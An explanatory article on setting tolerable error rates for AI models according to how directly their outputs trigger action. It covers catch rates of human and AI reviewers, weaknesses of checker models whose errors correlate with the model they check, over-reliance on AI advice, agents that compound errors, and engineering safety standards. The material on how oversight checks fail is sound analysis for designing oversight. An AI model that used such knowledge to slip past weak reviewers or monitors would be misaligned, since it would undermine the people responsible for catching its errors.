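# Setting acceptable error rates for AI models by how directly their outputs trigger action

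## What does it mean for an output to be tightly coupled to action?

An AI model's output is tightly coupled to action when it quickly and directly causes an effect that people have little chance to stop or undo. For example, a wrong figure in a command to an infusion pump can kill a patient. Coupling is loose when people have time to look at the output, doubt it and do something else, so the same wrong figure in a draft letter may only briefly confuse a reader. All AI models make mistakes, and how many are tolerable depends heavily on what happens after the output.

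### One model in five arrangements

In this invented example, a bank uses a model to screen 100,000 payments a day for fraud. On a typical day, 200 of the payments are fraudulent. The model flags 500 payments, of which 160 are fraudulent and 340 are genuine. The 340 genuine payments it flags are *false positives*, and the 40 fraudulent payments it misses are *false negatives*. Together they make 380 wrong outputs, so the *model error rate*, the share of outputs that are wrong before any person or system checks them, is 0.38%.

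Still, 68% of the flags are wrong, because fraud is so rare that even a small error rate on genuine payments produces enough false alarms to outnumber the real catches. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues point out in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2015) that fraud is similarly rare in real card data.

Suppose first that the model only gives advice. Its flags appear on an analyst's screen beside the account history, and every payment goes through unless the analyst reviews the whole case and decides to stop it. A false positive wastes a few minutes of the analyst's time.

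Next, the bank moves to *approval*, where the software proposes a block and a person must agree before it takes effect. If the reviewers recognise 80% of the false positives, the other 68 genuine payments are still blocked. That 80% is the reviewers' *catch rate*, the share of errors that a later check stops before they take effect. The *residual error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong and still take effect, and it equals the model error rate × (1 − catch rate). For wrongful blocks alone, that is 0.34% × 0.2, or 0.068% of all payments.

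Under a *veto*, the software blocks the payment unless a person objects within ten minutes. If no reviewer responds in time, the payment is now blocked, whereas before it would have gone through. The reviewers judge flags as accurately as before, but they reach only half of them in time, so their catch rate falls to 40% and 204 wrongful blocks go ahead.

With a *later audit*, every block takes effect immediately and staff review the whole list the next day. Their catch rate is zero because a catch counts only if it comes before the block takes effect, but they lift 80% of the wrongful blocks after one day. With *no review*, all 340 blocks stand until the customers complain. We assume this takes five days on average, both here and wherever else the bank's staff have let a wrongful block stand.

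| Arrangement | False positives caught before a block | Wrongful blocks per day | Average days blocked per false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | No automatic block | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 80% | 68 | 1 |
| Veto | 40% | 204 | 3 |
| Later audit | 0% | 340 | 1.8 |
| No review | 0% | 340 | 5 |

The model is the same in every row and makes the same 380 errors on the same payments, so its accuracy in a laboratory test would also be the same. But the effect of an average false positive on a customer ranges from nothing to five days without the money.

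The audit does better than the veto in this example, even though it stops nothing in advance. Auditors see every block, while reviewers with a veto see only half, and the bank can lift a block after the audit. If the action were one the bank could not reverse, such as closing a sale at today's price, the audit would be little better than no review.

The 40 false negatives, by contrast, go through under approval, veto and audit alike, because staff review only flagged payments. The approval reviewers catch 80% of false positives but 72% of all errors (272 of 380). A bank that quotes a single catch rate can easily hide this difference.

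Loose coupling also delays action. When the model's output is only advice to an analyst, many of the 160 frauds it flagged will be complete before the analyst reads about them. Card companies therefore let software act first. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control in a typical system. Two run within milliseconds, before authorisation, two more run in near real time and can block the card, and only the last involves human investigators. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that investigators have time for only a small number of alerts, and that card companies learn of fraud in most other payments days later, if customers report it. One payment can therefore pass through several of these arrangements in turn, and the audit at the end is slow and incomplete.

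### What makes coupling tight

The most visible factor in how tightly an output is coupled to action is who triggers the action. If a person must approve it first, an overworked or absent reviewer delays it, but if it happens unless a person vetoes it, it goes ahead when the reviewer doesn't step in.

How tightly an output is coupled to action also depends on how much time passes before it takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for EU institutions, treats this interval as the critical one for human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). But the interval is only useful if someone can understand the problem within it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel. The wheel adds real safety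 at low speed with an attentive driver, but in dense motorway traffic with an inattentive one, it is "merely the illusion of control".

Scharre uses *damage potential* to mean the damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It depends on how hazardous the task is, how long correction takes, and how many actions the system can take in the meantime. He compares four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical, and supposes that all four use the same sensor and targeting algorithm. He then imagines that the algorithm mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

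The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked, so it can go wrong only within a small area, and the operator can stop firing more missiles. The Harpy, a munition that circles while it searches, has over two and a half hours and a wide area in which to find a wrong target, though it can hit only one. A drone that asks for approval before each strike is about as limited as the HARM, but one that needs no approval could keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles. This comparison is a thought experiment, but it illustrates how the same fault in the same algorithm can cause damage ranging from a single stray missile to a drone's whole load.

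The number of decisions also matters because software repeats its errors, and identical copies of a program all make the same ones. Scharre observes that people tend to be idiosyncratic, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. If the bank's model begins to flag every payment to one new supermarket, a reviewer who must approve each block will probably notice after a dozen. Without review, the model will keep blocking those payments all day in every branch.

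How much a late correction helps depends on how reversible the action is. Actions differ in how hard they are to reverse and how long reversal remains possible. A bank can lift a block in seconds, but that will not recover a flat the customer has already lost because the deposit did not arrive.

The remaining feature is whether later checks are independent. An *independent check* uses different information or methods from the model, so it does not fail for the same reasons. Suppose the bank adds a second reviewer who, like the first, recognises 80% of false positives. If the two reviewers err independently, they both miss 4% of false positives, which leaves about 14 wrongful blocks a day. If the second reviewer looks at the same screen and misses the same false positives as the first, the number stays at 68. A phone call to the customer is a far better second check than having another person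 review the model's score.

A human check has no effect when the operator depends entirely on the system's output. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output chiefly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation should treat the system as if it ran autonomously. By that reasoning, an approval step with a catch rate near zero belongs in the bottom row of the table, even if a person is formally responsible for approval.

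### Where the idea comes from

The sociologist Charles Perrow made "tight coupling" a central term of accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. According to his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, a tightly coupled system allows no delays, runs its steps in a fixed order, offers one way to reach the goal and has little slack in supplies or staff. *Normal Accidents*, an entry on the US patient-safety site PSNet, describes a tightly coupled process more simply as one that must finish within a certain time once it starts.

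Perrow distinguished coupling from complexity, which he defined as the tendency of parts to interact in ways that nobody foresaw. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, because one failure causes others and nobody can isolate it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and the dean can retract a bad decision. Perrow held that in systems with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. In Scharre's account of Three Mile Island, the decisive faults all occurred within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to find one wrongly closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find another that had stuck open.

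Critics accept much of Perrow's diagnosis. *Beyond Normal Accidents* credits his theory with recognising the difficulties but calls it unnecessarily pessimistic about dealing with them. Perrow's own examples give the critics some support, since he notes that separation rules and narrow routes made air traffic control less tightly coupled than it had been. The useful part of the theory for AI models is that designers can loosen coupling. Perrow was writing about links between the parts of a plant, but the same is true of the narrower link between one output and its effect.

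Research on remote control supplied the finer gradations. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests an action, carries it out if a person approves, carries it out unless a person vetoes it within a limited time, or acts and informs the person afterwards. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, condensed this research into five steps for weapons, with approval and a time-limited veto again next to each other.

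A single ladder, however, doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2000 that automation can apply to four separate functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one and hardly at all in another. In the bank example, the analysis is fully automatic in all five arrangements, so accuracy stays the same, and only the choice and execution pass from people to software. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) report a similar argument about AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a task over several steps. The argument is that designers can set autonomy independently of capability.

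Most public debate uses three coarser categories. By Scharre's definitions, a *human in the loop* must approve before the machine continues, and a *human on the loop* watches a machine that continues unless the person intervenes. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody can observe and correct the machine in time. Scharre compares this to a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out on returning whether it worked. In the bank example, approval puts a human in the loop and the veto puts one on the loop. The later audit and no review both leave the human out of the loop.

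The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are used inconsistently. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, reports that "on the loop" generally indicates human oversight of an otherwise automated process. On that wording, a bank could claim the label for an audit held the next day. By contrast, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on robotic weapons counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was very limited. The phrases also depend on which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice* describes a pilot who identifies a hostile aircraft and fires a missile that then guides itself to the target. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. Similarly, a bank manager who sets the threshold for flags is in a loop without ever seeing a payment. The features of coupling are harder to misrepresent, because someone can check how many minutes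 and how many decisions are involved and what it would take to undo the action.

They also determine when the evidence is needed. If reviewers must approve outputs before the bank acts on them, the bank can learn about its model's faults while reviewers are still stopping most of the errors. Where people lack the time, knowledge or skill to override a system, University of York guidance holds that they need enough confidence in it before it operates, and that human control is then the decision to let it run. The guidance also separates systems that become safe when they switch off from those that must keep running to stay safe. The bank can shut down its fraud model for an hour and accept some losses, but an aircraft in flight needs its flight controls to keep working.

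## How is a tolerable error rate calculated?

A model's tolerable error rate is the highest share of wrong outputs that keeps expected harm within a limit the organisation has set. The organisation calculates it by starting from that limit and working back through the steps between an output and its effect.

Multiplying the number of decisions a year by the residual error rate gives the number of errors that take effect, and multiplying by the average harm of each gives the total:

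Expected harm per year = decisions per year × model error rate × (1 − catch rate) × harm per uncaught error

Solving for the model error rate gives the highest tolerable value:

Tolerable model error rate = harm limit per year ÷ (decisions per year × (1 − catch rate) × harm per uncaught error)

If the limit is a number of errors instead of an amount of harm, the last term drops out. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and its owner will accept at most 10 uncaught serious errors.

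| Catch rate | Serious errors the model may make per year | Tolerable model error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 10 | 0.01% |
| 13.6% | about 12 | about 0.012% |
| 50% | 20 | 0.02% |
| 90% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1% |

The 13.6% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by the AI company about its coding agent. It reports an experiment in which paid testers stopped that share of dangerous commands. With a check that weak, the model must be almost as accurate as if it acted alone. Strong checks help far more, but slightly overestimating their strength can put errors well over the limit. If reviewers catch 80% of errors rather than the 90% the owner expected, 20 of the 100 errors get through, which is twice the limit.

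If errors occur independently, a system that averages 10 errors a year will exceed 10 in about four years out of ten. To stay at or below 10 in 95% of years, it has to average about 6, so every rate in the table would have to be almost 40% lower.

### Unequal costs and reversible errors

The formula gives every error the same weight, but a false positive and a false negative rarely cost the same. In the bank example, the fraud model wrongly flags 340 genuine payments a day and misses 40 frauds. If a wrongful block costs £10 and a missed fraud costs £500, the daily harm without review is £3,400 from wrongful blocks and £20,000 from missed frauds. False positives therefore make up 89% of the errors but 15% of the harm.

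Reviewers who must approve each block stop 72% of all errors but reduce the harm by only 12%. Even perfect reviewers of flagged payments would not reduce the £20,000. The bank therefore needs to calculate the harm from each type of error separately, using that type's error rate, catch rate and cost, and then add up the results.

The costs also determine the score at which the bank should block a payment, since most fraud models produce a score and leave the bank to choose the cut-off. If the score is an accurate probability of fraud, *p*, and a block prevents the whole loss, then blocking is worthwhile when *p* × £500 is greater than (1 − *p*) × £10, which is when *p* is above about 2%. At this cut-off the bank would tolerate up to 49 wrongful blocks to stop one fraud. If a wrongful block also cost £500, perhaps because customers were losing deposits on flats, the cut-off would be 50%.

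Reversibility lowers the harm per uncaught error. In the example of 100,000 decisions, suppose a serious error costs £1,000 if it stands and £50 if someone reverses it within a day. The limit of 10 errors then allows a loss of £10,000 a year. If staff reverse every error within a day, the tolerable error rate without prior review rises from 0.01% to 0.2%. If they find and reverse only 80% of errors, the average cost per error is £240 and the tolerable rate is about 0.042%. Making reversal free would raise it only to 0.05%, because each error that nobody finds still costs £1,000.

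The £50 has to include harm done during the day as well as the cost of repair. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify AI agents' actions in *Can You Undo It?* and point out that an action someone can compensate for may still cause serious harm before anyone does so. They call an action exactly restorable only if a full record of the previous state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore it without outside help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Disclosing a secret fails this test, however good the backups are. In their file experiments, restoring an old copy sometimes erased a colleague's later work.

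### Errors over many steps

If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing 20 steps correctly is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this relation to show that the number of steps an agent can complete with success probability *s* is roughly ln *s* ÷ ln *p*, where *p* is its accuracy per step. The chance of success falls below half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%.

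In a multi-step task, the tolerable error rate for each step is much lower than for the whole task. If at most 0.1% of 20-step tasks may fail, each step may fail only about 0.005% of the time.

Multiplying the success rates of each step overstates the risk of failure if later steps correct earlier errors. An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps but repairs half of them before they matter has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step and completes about 90% of 20-step tasks. If it repairs four-fifths, it completes about 96%. Designers can also build in correction. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors along the way.

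Without such a design, agents seem to repair few of their own mistakes. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) had models continue from 129 points where another agent had just made a genuine error. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases unaided and 27% with repair guidance. A repair rate of 16% would raise success over 20 steps only from 82% to 84%. However, the standard was strict, because the model had to finish the task as well as fix the error, and 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix.

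Simple compounding can also understate the problem, because one error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The more wrong totals the researchers planted earlier in the conversation, the more mistakes the models made later. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence the agent could have checked contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but the agent used that evidence in only about one in eight of those cases. The sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed an error and went on to succeed, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

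Data on whole tasks are hard to interpret too. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He later accepted new evidence, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that the failure rate falls during a task. If so, agents would do better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones.

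But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same data could arise even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure per step and the other half, the harder tasks, have a 10% chance. The average failure rate is 5.5% at the first step, but after 20 steps most of the harder tasks have failed and the average among the remaining tasks is about 2%. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two models received the same kind of task at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared.

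In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, most models' success rates fell faster between short and medium tasks than independent errors would predict, but the average success rate barely changed between long and very long tasks. Multiplying up from single steps could therefore overestimate or underestimate the failure rate, so an organisation that needs a failure rate for 50-step tasks should measure it on 50-step tasks.

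### When an average misleads

An expected 10 errors a year could mean 10 unrelated mistakes every year, or none for 99 years and 1,000 on one day in the hundredth. The formula gives the same result for both, but an organisation that could easily handle the scattered errors might not survive the cluster. Insurers face this problem with AI. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. A limit on average harm therefore needs to be paired with a limit on how much damage a single fault can do before someone stops it, which is what Scharre's damage potential measures.

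Correlated errors also make a check less effective. Suppose a second model checks the first, and each is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the checker is wrong on 5% of the questions the first model gets wrong, so it catches 95% of the first model's errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between the errors in models' answers. With that correlation, both models are wrong on about 1.4% of questions, which is 29% of the first model's errors, so the checker catches 71%. The check then multiplies the tolerable error rate by about 3.5 instead of 20.

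Agreement between the two models doesn't show that they are right, since they also agree when they share a mistake. Choosing a more accurate checker may not solve this problem. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Averages also mislead when a few errors cause most of the harm. If 999 errors cost £10 each and one costs £1 million, the true average is about £1,010. An auditor who examines 300 of the 1,000 at random has a 70% chance of missing the expensive one, and would then put the average at £10. It is safer to sort errors by severity and set a limit for each class, as the worked example does by counting only serious errors. The catch rate must then apply to the same class, because reviewers who spot 90% of spelling mistakes may spot far fewer wrong doses.

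Finally, the catch rate can depend on the model error rate. In the table above, a model that errs in 0.1% of cases with a 90% catch rate lets through 10 errors a year, the same number as a model that errs in 0.01% of cases with no review. If the owner switches to the better model and the reviewers stop checking its outputs, the residual error rate stays the same.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows that this can happen even when the reviewer behaves sensibly. In the model, a person checks an AI draft until another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to sort out after release, the person stops when the chance of an undetected error has fallen to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. This threshold does not depend on the starting error rate, so a draft with a 10% chance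 of error and one with a 2% chance both go out with a 0.85% chance, and the better model only saves checking time. Quality improves only once the model errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, when checking no longer saves time.

Reviewers do worse when they overestimate the model's accuracy. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking drafts that each contained nine financial figures. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of drafts. It missed none when given the true rate. The experiment used one AI model as reviewer, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

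### A simulation of nurses who rely on AI

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a study in the journal JMIR Nursing, builds this dependence into an estimate of how accurate a clinical AI must be. The study defines reliance as the probability that a nurse follows the AI's recommendation, and calculates:

Error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

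This is the same relation as before, with reliance in place of one minus the catch rate. Reliance itself depends on the AI's accuracy *A*, the nurse's experience *E* (years divided by 10) and the task's complexity *C* (0, 0.5 or 1):

Reliance = 0.471 + 0.201*A* − 0.20*E* + 0.20*C* + 0.10(*A* × *E*) + 0.10(*A* × *C*)

For a new nurse on a complex task with an AI that is 50% accurate, reliance is 0.82, so the nurse catches 18% of the AI's mistakes and the error rate is 41%. At 90% accuracy, reliance rises to 0.94 and the nurse catches only 6% of the mistakes, but the error rate falls to about 9% because the AI makes far fewer of them.

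Tajima simulated 27 combinations of accuracy, experience and complexity, with 10,000 trials each, and separately calculated the lowest accuracy that would meet four error targets:

| Nurse and task | Error below 5% | Below 10% | Below 15% | Below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nurse, complex task | 94.9% | 89.4% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| New nurse, simple task | 92.5% | 84.5% | 75.9% | 67.0% |
| Ten years' experience, complex task | 94.2% | 87.9% | 81.2% | 74.0% |
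| Ten years' experience, simple task | 90.9% | 80.6% | 68.6% | 53.9% |

The model's required accuracy varies by 24 percentage points with the nurse and the task when the target is loosest, but by only four when it is strictest. Meeting a strict target depends almost entirely on the model's accuracy, because nurses in this simulation follow most of its advice.

The main version assumes that a nurse who overrides the AI is always right. Tajima also tried a version in which nurses can make mistakes. This made little difference for new nurses on complex tasks, since they seldom override the AI. For experienced nurses on simple tasks, the 10% target was unreachable even with a perfectly accurate AI when the nurses' own accuracy was 70% or lower.

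None of these numbers should serve as a standard for a hospital. The data on reliance came from 3,502 online workers who guessed whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The data consist of nine points, which determine only the baseline and the effect of accuracy. The confidence interval for that effect runs from 0.023 to 0.234. Tajima chose the other four coefficients from theory and the error targets to cover a plausible range.

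The required accuracy changed little when Tajima moderately varied the assumed coefficients, but it depends much more on whether nurses can tell good advice from bad. The main version of the simulation assumes that nurses rely on both equally. If they follow wrong advice only half as often as this version assumes, the accuracy that new nurses need on complex tasks to meet the 20% target drops from 78% to 52%. A hospital therefore most needs to measure how often its nurses catch wrong advice, and the simulation had no data from nurses on this.

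### Can all harms go on one scale?

All of these calculations add up harms, and some people object that certain harms should not be added. A wrongful arrest is not equivalent to any number of delayed payments. The people harmed are often not those who benefit from faster decisions, and total harm can fall while one group's share of it grows.

Setting separate limits for each kind of harm and each affected group partly answers this objection, because nobody then has to convert arrests into pounds. But any limit above zero implies a trade-off. Suppose a hospital accepts 10 serious errors a year and could prevent five of them by spending £1 million on extra reviewers. If it could afford this and declines, it has valued preventing each error at less than £200,000, even if nobody wrote that figure down.

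Lijo's *break-even defect cost* is the time each extra error would have to take up to cancel out the time a tool saves. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. The calculation leaves open how serious an error is, so people who think the error in question is far worse than 600 minutes of lost time can reject the tool.

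Setting a threshold involves a choice about harm, but that choice may be unfair, and those at risk might not have agreed to it. People who believe a machine should never cause a particular harm can consistently set the limit for that harm at zero. The tolerable error rate is then also zero unless the check catches every error, so in practice the model may advise on the decision but not make it.

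## How do engineering standards treat software that acts alone?

Engineering standards require engineers to analyse and test software more thoroughly when its faults could do more harm and when people or other equipment have less chance to intervene. They rarely set an error rate that software acting alone must meet.

### The US military's control categories

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, applies this principle in a single table. The categories and figures below come from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The current edition is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

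For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. The Department of Defense considers this inadequate for software, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. Software is usually specific to one application, so engineers can't estimate its reliability from past failures as they do for a pump or a relay. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over hardware. It has five categories:

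1. *Autonomous* software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and no person or device can reliably detect a fault and intervene before an accident.
2. *Semi-autonomous* software also controls such hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category includes displays that require an operator to take a set action immediately.
3. *Redundant fault tolerant* software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and several independent safeguards protect against each hazard. Software that supplies information for critical decisions also belongs here if it has the same safeguards.
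4. *Influential* software gives operators safety-related information, but they don't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. *No safety impact* software neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety-related information.

A display that requires an immediate response is semi-autonomous even though a human acts. The operator carries out the software's instruction and has no means of checking it, so if the display is wrong, late or blank, the operator does nothing and the accident happens.

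Human approval alone isn't enough for category 3 either, because the definition also requires redundant, independent safeguards. A system doesn't qualify if its reviewer approves commands by looking only at the software's own output.

Engineers then combine the category with the worst credible harm. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, cause irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. Critical accidents include those that could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal ones could cost someone a day's work or at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible. The result is a *software criticality index* from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

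| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the *level of rigor*, the minimum set of tasks engineers must perform. At index 1 they analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed that the software belongs there.

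Suppose an army depot has a truck with a vision model that looks for people in its path. A mistake could kill someone, so the severity is always catastrophic. If the model releases the brakes itself and nothing else could stop the truck in time, the software is in category 1 and its index is 1.

The depot could instead require an operator to confirm each command to move, and fit laser scanners and a pressure-sensitive bumper that can each stop the truck independently. That puts the software in category 3, with an index of 2. If a driver in the cab watches the road and uses the model only to see which parts of the depot are busy, the software is in category 4, with an index of 3. The model makes the same mistakes in all three arrangements, but the engineers have less to do in each successive one.

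If the truck drives itself but an operator must press a stop button whenever the model's display shows a person ahead, the software is in category 2. Its index is still 1, the same as for the truck that acts alone. Adding an operator who depends on the display therefore doesn't reduce the amount of analysis the depot must do when a mistake could kill someone.

The model's measured accuracy doesn't affect the index. If the depot cut the model's error rate by 99%, the engineers would still have the same tasks to do. They can leave tasks undone, but the programme manager must then record the software's contribution to risk as high (for index 1) and either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk.

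The tasks are also broad. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the military standard for defining few specific ways to reduce each level of risk, and proposes borrowing more from the car industry. Military units can adapt the scheme. Under one Air Force supplement, a test complex treats as "high" every risk that Change 1 would class as "serious".

### Can the driver avert the harm?

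Carmakers use ISO 26262, a voluntary standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity (S0 to S3), by how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (E0 to E4), and by its *controllability* (C0 to C3), which is how well the driver or other people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. These ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

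A study for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, applied the method to automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. In one scenario the system steers too little at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, and the car leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle. The crash could be fatal (S3), and cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in such conditions (E4). At that severity and exposure, the rating depends on the driver:

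| Can people avert the harm? | Rating |
|---|---|
| Simply controllable (C1) | ASIL B |
| Normally controllable (C2) | ASIL C |
| Difficult to control or uncontrollable (C3) | ASIL D |

For hazards rated at least S1, E1 and C1, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the severity, exposure and controllability numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. One step of controllability therefore affects the rating as much as one step of exposure. An uncontrollable failure in a fairly common situation gets the same rating as an equally severe but normally controllable one in a very common situation.

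For *partial automation*, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road, the rating depends heavily on how attentive the driver is assumed to be. The researchers rated the scenario's hazard, too little steering, at ASIL B for systems designed to keep the driver engaged, but at ASIL D, the same as for a fully self-driving car, for systems that let the driver's attention wander.

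They made this distinction because drivers had reportedly misused such systems despite warnings in the owner's manual. One study they cite found that a disengaged driver takes about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, while others suggest that attention returns to the road only after about 10 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 360 metres in 10 seconds. A company that assumed drivers follow the manual could therefore underrate the hazard by two levels.

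An engaged driver doesn't lower every rating. The researchers rated steering too hard and forcing the car out of its lane a D at every level of automation. They assumed that nothing limited how strongly the system could turn the wheel, so a designer who added a limit might justify a lower rating.

ISO 26262 can give more credit than the military standard for a human who can intervene. It lowers the rating of a fatal hazard from D to B when a driver can easily control it, while the military standard doesn't lower the index at all for the depot operator with the stop button. One good reason for the difference is that an attentive driver can see the road without the lane-centring system, but the depot operator sees only what the model displays. Process-safety rules for chemical plants also give operators some credit for responding to alarms.

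However, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electronics, so a high rating under it is not evidence that a vision model rarely misreads a lane marking. The NHTSA study excluded perception failures that occur while the electronics are working properly, such as those caused by poor light. These errors matter most for a learned vision model. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with such performance limits.

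### Schemes written for AI

Most established safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it in safety functions, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469. This technical report from two international standards bodies is also available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It gives an example of how to classify AI by its role in safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
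|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system but unable to make decisions automatically, as in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, whose resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, whose resulting function cannot make decisions automatically |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly |
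| D | Separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function |

The classification also depends on how well engineers can assess the technology. In Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In Class II, engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods, and in Class III nobody yet knows how to reduce the risk enough. One product can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

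If the depot truck relies on its vision model to avoid people, the model is at usage level A1. If conventional scanners take over that safety function, the model moves to level C, because its mistakes now affect only how often the scanners have to stop the truck. The depot could make this change without retraining the model and would no longer need to show that the model is a reliable safety device.

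The classification is less useful for deciding how much evidence to collect. For Class II technology, every level from A1 to C has the same entry, "appropriate set of requirements", which developers have to interpret case by case. At the same levels, there are no suitable methods for Class III technology. Only level D allows the AI to keep learning while in use. Nemko, a testing and certification company, lists the lack of numerical targets for AI among the report's limitations.

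TR 5469 also warns that a human supervisor may not reduce risk enough and can even add to it. In its example, a self-driving car slows down on black ice. The driver can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car slowed, and takes over.

The report offers guidance, and a set of technical specifications called TS 22440 is due to follow. Part 1 will contain requirements for AI used in safety functions, according to the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body. A committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* document of application examples, was open for comment until 11 April 2026.

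In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) distinguishes four levels of AI based on the relationship between the system and its user. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists people, and at Level 2 it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

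These levels measure coupling differently from the military categories. An AI warning to climb immediately would apparently be Level 1, since the pilot still decides and acts. Under MIL-STD-882E, it would be semi-autonomous if a missing or late warning could lead to a collision.

Besides the level, EASA expects the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. An AI tool may not need formal qualification if the aviation company fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need it if staff rely on unverified outputs in safety-related work. EASA adds that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

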